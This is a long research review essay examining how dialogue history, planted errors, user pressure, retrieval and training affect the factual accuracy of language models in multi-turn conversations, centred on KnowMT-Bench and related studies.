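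Newer models can still do worse after a conversation that should make no difference, although GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in coding in every multi-turn condition. None of these tasks requires a factual paragraph, though, and a few extra sentences could explain a lower factual F1 but not a wrong database query. Finding out whether current models still lose points on KnowMT-Bench would require running it again, preferably with a higher token limit and separate significance tests for precision and recall.

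## Why earlier turns change the last answer

At the end of a dialogue, most models in KnowMT-Bench used more text per supported fact, lost some factual F1 and seemed to contradict the gold answer slightly more often. Chen and colleagues tested whether the history causes this through its length, its mistakes, or its format as a series of chat turns. They concluded that length mainly makes answers wordier for the facts they contain, and that mistakes in the model's earlier replies make answers less accurate. Their evidence about mistakes is convincing for contradictions but weaker for factual F1, which rose in three experiments that kept the model's mistakes or gave it worse ones.

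### Longer histories

Chen and colleagues grouped the dialogues by number of turns, from two to five, and calculated how far each score moved from the score for the same questions asked alone:

relative change = (score in dialogue − score alone) / score alone.

A model that scores 20% on the last questions alone and 18% on them in dialogue has a relative change of −10%. Using each group's own baseline adjusts for differences in how hard the last questions are, but a history may still lower scores more on some kinds of question than on others. Also, only 81 dialogues have five turns.

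They also had Qwen-2.5-7B answer the last questions again with different limits on how many tokens of history it was given. Here the last questions are the same at every limit, so their difficulty can't affect the comparison.

In these tests, tokens per supported fact rose steadily as the history grew. Factual F1 fell slightly. Hallucination F1 showed no clear trend, though one would be hard to detect because most answers score zero. Tannenbaum also found longer answers in real conversations, where GPT-5.4-mini averaged 110 words when it had the earlier messages and 96 when it had only the last one.

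Using a token limit to cut a history from 1,000 tokens to 500 also removes about half of its mistakes, its useful facts and the model's own prose. A model that has just written two long replies might write a third in the same style, whatever the total length of the history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary, and the median length of four models' new replies fell by about 25%. That could be because the history was shorter or because the models no longer had long replies to imitate. Comparing a history of many short replies with one of a few long replies, at the same total length, would separate the two explanations.

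### Histories without mistakes

To find out whether mistakes in earlier replies matter, Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's earlier replies for 100 of the finance questions with answers that people had researched using search engines and other tools. The questions stayed the same. The model's last answers then had a higher factual F1, a lower hallucination F1 and fewer tokens per supported fact than when it saw its own replies. They were also better on all three measures than its answers to the same questions asked alone.

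The researched replies must have done more than remove mistakes from the history, because the model did better than when it was asked the question alone. A question asked alone has no mistakes before it, so removing mistakes should at best have brought the model back to that level.

The researched replies may have contained facts that the last question needed. Someone researching current vehicle tax policy in the UK would probably open the government's vehicle tax page, which is also the source of the gold answer about Northern Ireland. If their reply mentioned the paper insurance certificate, the model could copy that detail. Chen and colleagues don't report checking the researched replies for must-have facts. The replies may also have been more concise than the model's own. Imitating them would then have reduced the number of unsupported statements, which is enough to raise factual F1.

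A fairer test would correct only the false statements in the model's own replies and leave the other wording unchanged. Using other subjects would also help, because finance is an odd choice for testing whether a model's mistakes lead to more contradictions. Across all 300 finance questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's hallucination F1 was slightly lower in dialogue (2.12%) than when the questions were asked alone (2.29%), while on the medical and legal questions it rose from 4.26% alone to 4.84% in dialogue.

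### Planted mistakes

Chen and colleagues also did the reverse by adding mistakes to a history. They selected 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well when asked alone, with a factual F1 of at least 60% and no contradictions. They then changed the turn just before the last question in three ways.

| Content of the previous turn | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the last question | Least harm | More harm |
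| Related to the last question | Not tested | Most harm |

Factual F1 fell and hallucination F1 rose when the earlier turns changed from correct but unrelated content to unrelated errors, and again when they changed to related errors. Related errors also made the answers much less concise. The pattern was the same when the model received the history and the question as one long prompt, so the harm doesn't depend on the chat format.

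The choice of questions makes some decline likely whatever the history contains. GPT-4o's factual F1 on questions asked alone averages 29%, so its scores on these 85 questions are its best results, and lucky wording or a lenient verdict probably raised some of them a little. Almost any change to the input would tend to lower them. Hallucination F1 starts at zero, so it can only go up. The drop from the original scores is therefore weak evidence that the earlier turns do harm, but the three kinds of content can still be compared with each other because they precede the same questions.

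Choosing questions that the model already answers well could also make the harm look smaller than it usually is. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested how models respond to repeated pressure from a user. By the fourth turn, models had changed up to 50% of their initially wrong answers but only about 10% of their initially correct ones. Planted errors might likewise do more harm on questions where the model's knowledge is less reliable.

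The table has no result for correct, related content, so we can't be sure that related errors do the most harm because they are false. Any related content could change the last answer, for example by leading the model to leave out what it has already said. The researched histories are the nearest substitute, and they helped, which makes falsehood the likelier cause. But that test used a different model and different questions.

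Independent evidence also suggests that a conversation most affects answers to questions about its own subject. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B answered 99% of general factual questions correctly with no history and 95% after a conversation about chakras. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%. The set of chakra questions may be small, since 7 correct answers out of 9 would give 77.8%, but the difference between the two drops is very large.

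None of this shows how often mistakes cause harm in an ordinary dialogue. Chen and colleagues planted errors in every history, whereas GPT-4o's own histories lowered its factual F1 by only 0.9 points across the benchmark.

### Mistakes that models make themselves

Chen and colleagues studied natural mistakes by comparing the quality of a model's earlier replies with the quality of its last answer. The correlation was 0.36 for factual F1 and 0.25 for hallucination F1. Squared, these correlations mean that the two share 13% and 6% of their variation. The reported p-values (0.0002 and 0.011) imply a sample of about 100 dialogues.

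A correlation of this size could arise even if the history had no effect, because a model that knows a topic well will tend to write both good early replies and a good last answer. Suppose that the quality of the history is connected to the last answer only through how well the model can answer the question alone. Then

*r*(history, last answer) = *r*(history, answer alone) × *r*(answer alone, last answer).

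If the correlations on the right were 0.5 and 0.7, the one on the left would be 0.35, almost exactly what Chen and colleagues found. Those two values are invented but not extreme. Chen and colleagues already have each model's score on the question when it is asked alone, so they could check whether a poor history goes with a larger drop from that score.

Swapping histories between models avoids this problem, because the last question and the model that answers it stay the same. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares each model's results when given the other model's history to its results when given its own.

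| Model answering | History written by | Factual F1 | Hallucination F1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Higher | Lower | Less text per supported fact |
| GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-7B | Higher | Much higher | Wordier answers |

The hallucination scores are what we would expect if models build on the mistakes in their history, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4o's factual F1 scores rose when it received a worse history. Chen and colleagues say that a good history acts as a guardrail, and that without it GPT-4o includes more facts but also more false claims, which describes the result but doesn't explain it.

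The two histories also differ in style. Qwen-2.5-7B's last answers use about twice as many tokens per supported fact as GPT-4o's, so the two models' earlier replies probably differ in a similar way. GPT-4o may have written longer answers because it was continuing a wordier conversation. If the longer answers raised factual recall enough, factual F1 could rise despite the extra statements.

The swap also shows that we can't split the gap between two models' scores into a fixed part from the history and a fixed part from the last answer, because the split depends on which history we use for the comparison. GPT-4o scores higher than Qwen-2.5-7B when each has its own history. If both have Qwen-2.5-7B's history, GPT-4o's score rises and its lead grows. If both have GPT-4o's history, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rises and the lead shrinks.

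### Do models repeat their own errors?

A much simpler task gives clearer evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of these were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

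Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but still did worse when it contained mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that earlier wrong answers make another more likely because of how models learn. Much of their training consists of predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. The researchers noticed that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning.

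In KnowMT-Bench, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did lose factual F1 in dialogue. Their loss may have a different cause, or they may have had too few tokens to reason properly. The tasks are also very different. The running-total task requires no factual knowledge, each answer builds on the last, and the effect was measured after 100 turns. A KnowMT-Bench dialogue has at most four turns before a question that stands alone.

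Huang and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in real conversations. They had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies in 150 conversations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 104 of the replies (14.3%) for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier one. Of the flagged replies, 27 (3.7% of all replies) carried over a false fact. Many of the others reused unsuitable code or stuck to an earlier interpretation after the user had changed the request. Models in HalluHard similarly repeat faulty references.

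To rule out length as the cause, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies in those conversations with unrelated text of the same length. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the judge flagged none of the new replies. Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of the earlier replies was responsible.

This is probably right, but the result was close to guaranteed. A model can't carry over a false fact that is no longer in the history, so a judge looking for carried-over facts should find none. The researchers also retested only the flagged replies, so they would have missed any new mistakes the filler caused in the others. Having a judge check the new replies for errors of any kind would be a better test of length.

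An early error doesn't always lead to more errors, even in the next sentence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) changed the opening sentence of biographies that a model had written, then had the model continue from there. In one example, Harrison Ford's date of birth was changed from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. These changes lowered the factual precision of the first sentence by about 14%, but lowered the second sentence's by only 0.5%. What comes next in a biography rarely depends on the exact date of birth. An earlier mistake is more likely to do harm if it is relevant to what the model has to say next, which fits the finding that planted errors did the most damage when they were related to the last question.

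### The chat format

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the chat format by putting the earlier turns and the last question into one long prompt and telling the model to write the last answer again. Factual F1 was higher than in the normal dialogue, and even higher than when the question was asked alone. The answers also became more concise, but hallucination F1 rose.

The loss in factual F1 disappeared even though the prompt contained the same earlier replies, with the same mistakes, and was about as long as the dialogue. Length and mistakes are therefore unlikely to cause the loss, though the mistakes may still have contributed to the higher hallucination score.

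Chen and colleagues propose that the chat format makes models more cautious and wordy, and that a single prompt removes this effect. The wordiness fits their main results, in which most of the loss came from extra statements that the gold answer didn't support. They don't measure caution directly, for example by counting qualifications or refusals. The single prompt also included an instruction to write the last answer, which may have focused the model on the question regardless of format. Adding the same instruction to the normal dialogue would test this.

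An unrelated opening question had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues added a question from a different field before each standalone question and each dialogue, then retested Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Setting | Factual F1 | Hallucination F1 | Tokens per supported fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 19.86% | 3.52% | 367 |
| Unrelated question, then the question | 19.50% | 3.43% | 367 |
| Dialogue | 17.68% | 3.82% | 544 |
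| Unrelated question, then the dialogue | 20.48% | 4.81% | 536 |

In dialogue, the unrelated question raised factual F1 by 2.8 points, to slightly above the score for the question alone. Hallucination F1 rose by about a quarter. The model used slightly less text per supported fact despite the longer history, so more history doesn't always mean a wordier answer. Chen and colleagues think the change of subject interrupted the cautious style the dialogue had produced, but they tested only one model and report no significance test for the difference.

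The second row of the table may be more informative. If the model replied to the unrelated question before it got the real one, as it does with earlier questions elsewhere in the benchmark, this was a two-turn chat with almost no loss and no extra text. In that case, the chat format alone doesn't cause the problem, and the related questions or the replies to them must contribute. A model that has already discussed a subject may add background to connect its new answer to the earlier ones, and a gold answer written for the question alone wouldn't support that background. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain why precision fell for every model while recall hardly changed on average.

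To look for signs of harm inside two models, Chen and colleagues also measured each model's attention to the history while it wrote the parts of its last answer that contained supported facts. They counted attention to a token as positive if more of it would have made the answer more likely, and negative if less likely. The averages were slightly negative, at −0.0025 for Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.0029 for Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the history acts as noise. But Llama-3.1-8B was the one model whose factual F1 rose in dialogue, so a negative average doesn't reliably accompany a drop in F1.

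### False statements from the user

The scripted users in KnowMT-Bench only ask questions, but a real user may also state something false. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared several ways a wrong answer can come up before the model answers a question. Each condition covered 7,000 cases from 14 model-dataset combinations, with the same wrong answers and final prompt.

| Earlier in the conversation | Final answers that followed the wrong answer |
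|---|---|
| No mention of the wrong answer | 9.9% |
| Quoted as a false claim | 15.1% |
| Mentioned as false | 17.9% |
| Mentioned neutrally | 27.7% |
| Pressed on the model by the user | 41.2% |

The paper correctly concludes that exposure to a wrong answer isn't enough to explain the effect of pressure. But a neutral mention alone raised the rate at which models gave that answer by 17.8 points, more than half of the 31.3-point rise under pressure. Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the effect either. In the third of cases where the wrong answer was least plausible, its average probability without pressure was 0.01%, yet models gave it 23.3% of the time after pressure, compared with 60.5% in the most plausible third.

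*Not One Belief* (2026) attributes even more of the effect to the answer the user states. When the user named a plausible wrong answer, many correct replies became wrong. When the user named the right answer, many wrong replies became correct, whether or not the user also said the model was wrong. When the user objected without naming an alternative, answers became unstable but did not shift in any particular direction. Disagreement probably still has some effect, since pressure had a larger effect than a neutral mention in *Reset Is Not Recovery*.

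*Not One Belief* also found that asking the model again or agreeing with it corrected almost none of its errors. The scripted questions in KnowMT-Bench never correct the model, so a false statement in an early reply will usually remain uncorrected when the model gets the last question.

A false statement can also lower accuracy even if the model doesn't repeat it. Dutta and colleagues examined 126 cases in which one of five models had accepted a false correction and was then asked the question again with the whole argument in its context. The model answered correctly in 68 cases, gave the false answer in 20, declined to answer or hedged in 36, and gave some other answer in 2. Hallucination F1 would miss the cases in which the model declined, because they add no contradictions.

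The earlier turns lowered accuracy even without the false statement. When the researchers removed the argument but kept the original question and the model's own correct reply, Llama 3.2 3B got 23 of its 46 questions right, compared with 42 when it had no history. The final prompt included an instruction to disregard any prior claims, which the model may have applied to its own correct answer.

The effect also varies greatly between models. In Dutta and colleagues' main experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B accepted the false answer to 62 of 67 questions, then answered all 62 correctly when asked again in the same conversation. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer to 300 of 313 questions and answered only 24 of those correctly afterwards. The two models had different sets of questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

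Most of these experiments use questions with short answers. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested longer medical replies in *MHB*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite conversations from HealthBench so that the user's and the assistant's earlier turns contained false or misleading claims. In one example, a user reports severe chest pains and sweating. In the original conversation, the assistant advises calling emergency services, but in the rewritten version it says the cause may be stress or fatigue. The user then asks about the best way to rest, and a good reply has to reject the earlier advice.

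Another model checked each last reply against criteria that doctors had reviewed. Claude 4 Sonnet's replies failed the lowest share of criteria, 16.5%, and Llama 4 Scout's failed the highest, 79.3%. Lu and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate, although a reply can also fail a criterion by leaving out necessary advice.

Without reported results for the original conversations, we can't tell how much of the failure the false claims caused. The rewriting could also change the last question. In the chest pain example, the user originally asked whether to call 911. A matched test would need a last question that makes sense after either version of the conversation, such as "What should someone with severe chest pains and sweating do?"

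## What reduces the loss

Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy on Qwen models: giving the model documents to answer from, cleaning up the dialogue history, and training the model further in medicine or finance. Several of these raised factual F1 in dialogue above the original score for the question asked alone, so they must do more than repair the history, for example by supplying missing knowledge or making the answer more concise.

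### Retrieval

In the retrieval tests, Chen and colleagues varied when Qwen-2.5-7B searched and what it used as the query. Each search found 15 passages, a second model kept the best five, and Qwen-2.5-7B was instructed to answer only from those.

| Setting | When it searches | Query | Factual F1 | Hallucination F1 | Tokens per supported fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Never | None | 19.86% | 3.52% | 367 |
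| Dialogue | Never | None | 17.68% | 3.82% | 544 |
| Alone | Once | The question | 40.77% | 1.87% | 194 |
| Dialogue | Last turn | Last question | 40.19% | 2.27% | 305 |
| Dialogue | Last turn | Whole dialogue | 39.70% | 2.58% | 252 |
| Dialogue | Every turn | Current question | 41.01% | 2.01% | 231 |
| Dialogue | Every turn | Whole dialogue so far | 37.82% | 2.35% | 265 |

Retrieval more than doubled factual F1, whether questions were asked alone or in dialogue, but the search was unusually easy. Chen and colleagues built the search pool from the benchmark's own reference documents, so it contained the pages behind the gold answers and few others that could be confused with them. A search of the open web has to find the right page among millions, some of which are wrong or out of date.

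Much of the gain from retrieval probably comes from supplying knowledge the model lacked. One question is how long a patient stays on each dose of Saxenda, a weight-loss drug. Without retrieval, the model answered two weeks and ended the schedule at 1.8 mg. With the dosing instructions in its prompt, it gave the correct schedule of one week per dose, up to 3 mg. A model can make this kind of mistake even when a question has no earlier turns.

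Without retrieval, factual F1 is 2.2 points lower when the question is asked in dialogue than when it is asked alone. With a single search on the last question, the gap shrinks to 0.6 points, even though the model still sees all its earlier replies, including any mistakes. Good passages can therefore make up for most of the loss without improving the dialogue history. However, the model still uses more tokens per supported fact in dialogue than alone, 57% more with the search and 48% more without retrieval.

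Searching at every turn, with the current question as the query, cuts that difference to 19%. This may be partly because the model writes shorter earlier replies when it works from passages, and the last answer then follows their style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because searching only at the last turn, with the whole dialogue as the query, left the earlier replies unchanged and still lowered the token count from 305 to 252.

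Chen and colleagues say that searching at every turn reverses the loss, because it scored 41.01%, compared with 40.77% for retrieval on the question alone. The difference is only 0.24 percentage points, and they report no significance test.

The search pool may also have helped this scheme in particular, because it holds documents only for the final questions. A search on how UK vehicle tax has evolved would probably return the government's vehicle tax page, because nothing else in the pool is closer. The model could then mention the Northern Ireland documents before the user asks about them. Annotators had tried to remove earlier questions that gave away such facts, but searching this pool could bring the facts back.

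### What to search for

In KnowMT-Bench, searching with the question alone scored 0.5 points higher than searching with the whole dialogue when the model searched once, and 3.2 points higher when it searched at every turn. Katsis and colleagues also found that the question alone worked better in MTRAG. Searching with the full conversation, or even a few turns of it, often returned the same passages repeatedly.

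Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, got the opposite result for most of the search methods they tested. They took 750 questions that require combining several facts and had a simulated user reveal each one clue by clue. Averaged over ten models and seven search methods, splitting the question this way cost 5.1 points when the query contained all the user's messages and 7.1 when it contained only the latest. (Their F1 measures word overlap with a short answer.)

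The two results are compatible. A single clue isn't a complete question, so searching with it alone misses what the user said before, but the last question in KnowMT-Bench contains everything the search needs. Handa and Azad also left the model's replies out of their long queries, while Chen and colleagues included them.

Retrieval didn't remove the loss in Handa and Azad's test. Without search, splitting the question lowered the score by 4.0 points, or 17%. With the better query, the loss was larger in points but smaller as a percentage, at 11.7%. The search method with the highest scores on complete questions also lost the most points when the user split them up.

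### When retrieval lowers the score

Chen and colleagues describe one case in which retrieval made factual F1 much worse. The question was which two short-term debt instruments are most prevalent in the money market, and the gold answer was only Treasury bills and commercial paper. The model's answer included both instruments whether or not it used retrieval, but factual F1 fell from about 0.62 without retrieval to 0.125 with it.

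They attribute the drop to retrieved details drawing attention away from the point about prevalence. But the answer opens by calling these the two most prevalent instruments. The score more likely fell because a one-line gold answer doesn't support details such as the denominations of Treasury bills. If the answer covered every must-have fact, an F1 of 0.125 would mean the judge found support for only one statement in 15. The answer without retrieval also described issuers and maturities, so inconsistency in splitting the answers into statements or judging them may have added to the drop.

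### Cleaning the history

Chen and colleagues next tested four methods on Qwen-2.5-32B without retrieval. In one, the model selected the relevant parts of the history before answering, and in another it summarized the history first. They also tried a plain instruction to rely mainly on internal knowledge, and self-revision, in which the model criticizes its own answer and rewrites it.

| Setting | Factual F1 | Hallucination F1 | Tokens per supported fact |
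|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 22.91% | 2.77% | 365 |
| Dialogue, untreated | 22.05% | 3.12% | 434 |
| Plain instruction | 21.89% | 3.05% | 417 |
| Summary of the history | 24.05% | 3.28% | 259 |
| Selected history | 24.10% | 3.19% | 319 |
| Self-revision | 19.84% | 2.90% | 525 |

Qwen-2.5-32B was an odd choice for testing selection and summarization because it had lost only 0.9 points in dialogue. Each method added about 2 points, more than twice that loss.

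Chen and colleagues prefer selection to summaries because, they say, it removes noise instead of compressing it. But selection leads by only 0.05 points in factual F1, which is far too small to support a preference, and summaries produced more concise answers.

Neither method improved hallucination F1, though contradictions should have become rarer if the methods worked by removing mistakes from the history. The answers did become shorter relative to the facts they contained, and this ratio fell below its level when the question was asked alone. These results fit the view that much of the loss in factual F1 comes from extra statements.

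The results with summarized replies don't show that mistakes in the history are harmless, because the model probably left many of them in. It had no new information when it summarized its replies, so there was no obvious reason for it to drop a wrong tax rate it had stated confidently. By contrast, the researched replies that Chen and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B lowered hallucination F1.

Verified summaries also raised accuracy in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tested three models in dialogues of 100 turns. When the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with a verified summary of the current state. These dialogues test reasoning and are far longer than those in KnowMT-Bench, so the size of the gain won't carry over. A useful test on KnowMT-Bench would compare the model's own summaries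 with summaries that people had corrected.

Huang and colleagues tested shorter histories in real conversations, with GPT-5 judging the overall quality of the replies. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often did better than the full text. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it substantially, because many real messages depend on earlier ones. They also trained a classifier to decide, turn by turn, whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier replies. This approach kept over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens, a modest reduction.

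The plain instruction had almost no effect. Self-revision lowered hallucination F1 by 0.2 points, but it also lowered factual F1 by 2.2 points and produced answers with more text per fact. Chen and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Self-revision is a poor choice for a user who needs a complete answer, especially since hallucination F1 was still higher than when the question was asked alone.

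### Models trained on medicine and finance

HuatuoGPT (medicine) and Fin-R1 (finance) are versions of Qwen-2.5-7B that other developers trained further for those fields. If dialogue lowers factual accuracy mainly where a model's knowledge is weak, each should lose less accuracy in its own field. The table shows factual F1 first when the question is asked alone, then when it is asked in a dialogue.

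| Questions | Qwen-2.5-7B | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 29.6 → 27.4 | HuatuoGPT: 34.5 → 33.9 |
| Non-medical | 16.6 → 14.4 | HuatuoGPT: 18.0 → 18.1 |
| Finance | 16.5 → 14.6 | Fin-R1: 14.5 → 13.4 |
| Non-finance | 21.9 → 19.5 | Fin-R1: 22.5 → 20.1 |

HuatuoGPT scored higher than Qwen-2.5-7B throughout and lost less in dialogue. Its style explains the smaller loss better than its medical knowledge does, because the loss disappeared on the non-medical questions, where that knowledge should be of little use. On those questions, Qwen-2.5-7B went from 403 tokens per supported fact when asked alone to 603 in dialogue, while HuatuoGPT went from 267 to 227.

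Concise answers didn't make HuatuoGPT more reliable overall. Its hallucination F1 was better than Qwen-2.5-7B's on medical questions in dialogue (1.4% against 2.2%) but worse in the other three comparisons.

Fin-R1 did worse than the original model on finance and slightly better on everything else. Its developers trained it for financial reasoning, which wouldn't teach it facts such as what savings accounts NatWest offers. Fin-R1 also reasons before it answers, so the 1,024-token limit may have lowered its scores. With one model per field, we can't tell how much of either result comes from the subject of the training and how much from the training method.

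### Training on conversations

Another approach is to train a model on conversations. Graf and colleagues did this in TurnWise, but they measured general chat quality with a test designed to be insensitive to differences in factual knowledge. Their results therefore can't show whether such training would raise factual F1.

TurnWise's "Self" score compares a model's reply in a conversation with its own reply to the prompt alone. Its "Absolute" score compares the conversational reply with GPT-4's, and the AlpacaEval score, for prompts asked alone, provides a baseline for it. Nine of ten chat models scored below 50% on Self, including GPT-5.2 at 47.6%, so the conversation made their replies worse. Qwen 3 8B scored above 50%.

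To make training conversations, Graf and colleagues took single prompts from real chats and had GPT-4.1 write related requests or paraphrases to go before them. It wrote each one from the original prompt alone, which stops the subject from drifting. The original prompt comes last, as in KnowMT-Bench. For some of the training, they mixed in "self-talk", conversations in which a model writes the user's turns as well as its own.

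They added this material to the fine-tuning and preference tuning of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good replies, and preference tuning trains it to favour the better of two replies. MMLU in the table is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Self | Absolute | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, original | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 66.7 |
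| Plus 10,000 TurnWise conversations | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 61.4 |
| Plus 10,000 mixed conversations | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 63.2 |
| The same mix, cut to one turn | 40.2 | 16.9 | 25.5 | 59.7 |
| Preference tuning, no added conversations | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| Plus 20,000 mixed conversations | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 68.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the Self score by 12.8 points and preference tuning raised it by 9.2, but the score stayed below 50% with either method. Fine-tuning also lowered the MMLU score by 5.3 points, which would be a serious drawback for a model that has to answer factual questions. Preference tuning left the MMLU score unchanged.

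Much of the gain from fine-tuning didn't depend on multi-turn conversations. When Graf and colleagues cut the mixed conversations to one turn each, the Self score still rose by 10.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the full versions. The extra turns did more to narrow the gap between the Absolute and AlpacaEval scores, which shrank from 13.9 points to 8.6 with single turns and to 4.9 with full conversations.

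Worse earlier replies harmed chat quality only slightly. When the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them instead of GPT-4, Self scores fell by 1 to 2 points for five versions of Olmo 3 7B and rose by 0.3 for a sixth. The top two versions swapped places on Self, but the order on Absolute stayed the same.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, a separate project from KnowMT-Bench, used a model's own single-turn answers as the training target. Their tasks spread an instruction over several turns. They first trained the model to wait or ask for details while information was missing. Then they gave a fixed copy of the original model the whole instruction at once, and trained the conversational version to match it on the final answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, the training minimizes

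loss = (1/*T*) Σₜ *D*(*p*ₜ, *p*′ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the fixed copy's set of probabilities for token *t*, *p*′ₜ is the conversational version's, and *D* (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero when the two are identical.

Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters lost at least 31% of their accuracy on school maths problems when the instruction came in pieces. After training, they reached 92% to 100% of their original single-turn accuracy. Chen, Wu and Leskovec conclude that the models already had the ability to solve the problems but failed to use it in conversation. The size of the recovery supports this, at least for maths.

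The method would be easy to apply to KnowMT-Bench-style questions, since the fixed copy could answer the last question alone while the other version received the whole dialogue. If extra statements cause most of the loss, the method should remove them. But it would also teach the model to repeat any mistake it makes when given the last question alone, and training only on standalone questions could teach it to ignore the history even when the question depends on it.

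## Last questions that depend on earlier turns

KnowMT-Bench asks about vehicle tax in Northern Ireland in one complete question. A driver might instead ask which documents they need to tax a car, add that they will do it at a Post Office, and then mention that they live in Northern Ireland. The third message changes the correct answer even though it isn't a question.

The gold answer for this conversation has to take all three messages into account. A fair single-turn baseline has to include the same information in one rewritten question, such as "Which documents does a driver need to tax a car at a Post Office in Northern Ireland?" If the model does worse in the conversation than on the rewritten question, it made poorer use of the same information.

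### One instruction in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, made this comparison for six kinds of task. One is school maths. In their example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. Laban and colleagues split the problem into five pieces, which they call shards:

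1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the answer seems to be three hours. The fifth piece makes that answer wrong, so a model that has already given it has to replace it.

They presented the instructions in five ways:

| Condition | What the model receives |
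|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message |
| Split ("sharded") | One piece per turn |
| Recap | The split conversation, then a final message repeating every piece |
| Snowball | The split conversation, with each message also repeating the earlier pieces |

The concatenated condition checks whether splitting the instruction lost information or made it harder to follow. It also avoids a problem with rewritten questions, which require someone to interpret the conversation. But it only works if the user's messages contain everything the model needs. If the user asks about "the second one" in a list that the model wrote, the baseline has to include part of the model's reply.

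GPT-4o-mini plays the user in the split conversations, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The test scores each answer the model attempts, and the conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the pieces run out. This is more generous than scoring only the last answer, since the model can succeed at any turn.

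### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions, running each instruction ten times in each of the full, concatenated and split conditions. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split, with an average loss of 39%. Models kept 95.1% of their full-condition scores in the concatenated condition, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

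GPT-4.1's results are typical. It lost 38% on average across the six tasks.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarizing about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

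The 39% is an average of relative losses, so GPT-4.1's 13-point loss on summaries counts for more than its 24-point loss on Python functions.

None of these tasks asks a model to answer a factual question from memory. The summary task comes closest to long-form question answering, because the model has to cover the relevant points from the documents and cite them correctly. Losses on this task varied widely. GPT-4o's score fell from 23.9 to 10.6, but the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell only from 30.7 to 26.5.

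Splitting the instruction into fewer pieces didn't help much. In a smaller test with 31 instructions and two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made performance much less reliable.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each instruction to divide the loss into two parts. If *S* is the set of ten scores, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*,

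unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" measures a model's aptitude, which is how well it does in its good runs, and its unreliability, which is the gap between its good and bad runs. Splitting an instruction across several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The paper concludes that models mostly become less reliable rather than less able.

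This division depends partly on how they measure aptitude. In four of the six tasks, each answer scores 100 if right and 0 if wrong. Aptitude, the 90th percentile score over ten runs, is therefore 100 whenever at least two runs succeed. A model that solves a problem in nine of ten runs with the full instruction and three of ten with the split one shows no loss of aptitude, even though its success rate has fallen by two thirds. The drop in average score is easier to interpret.

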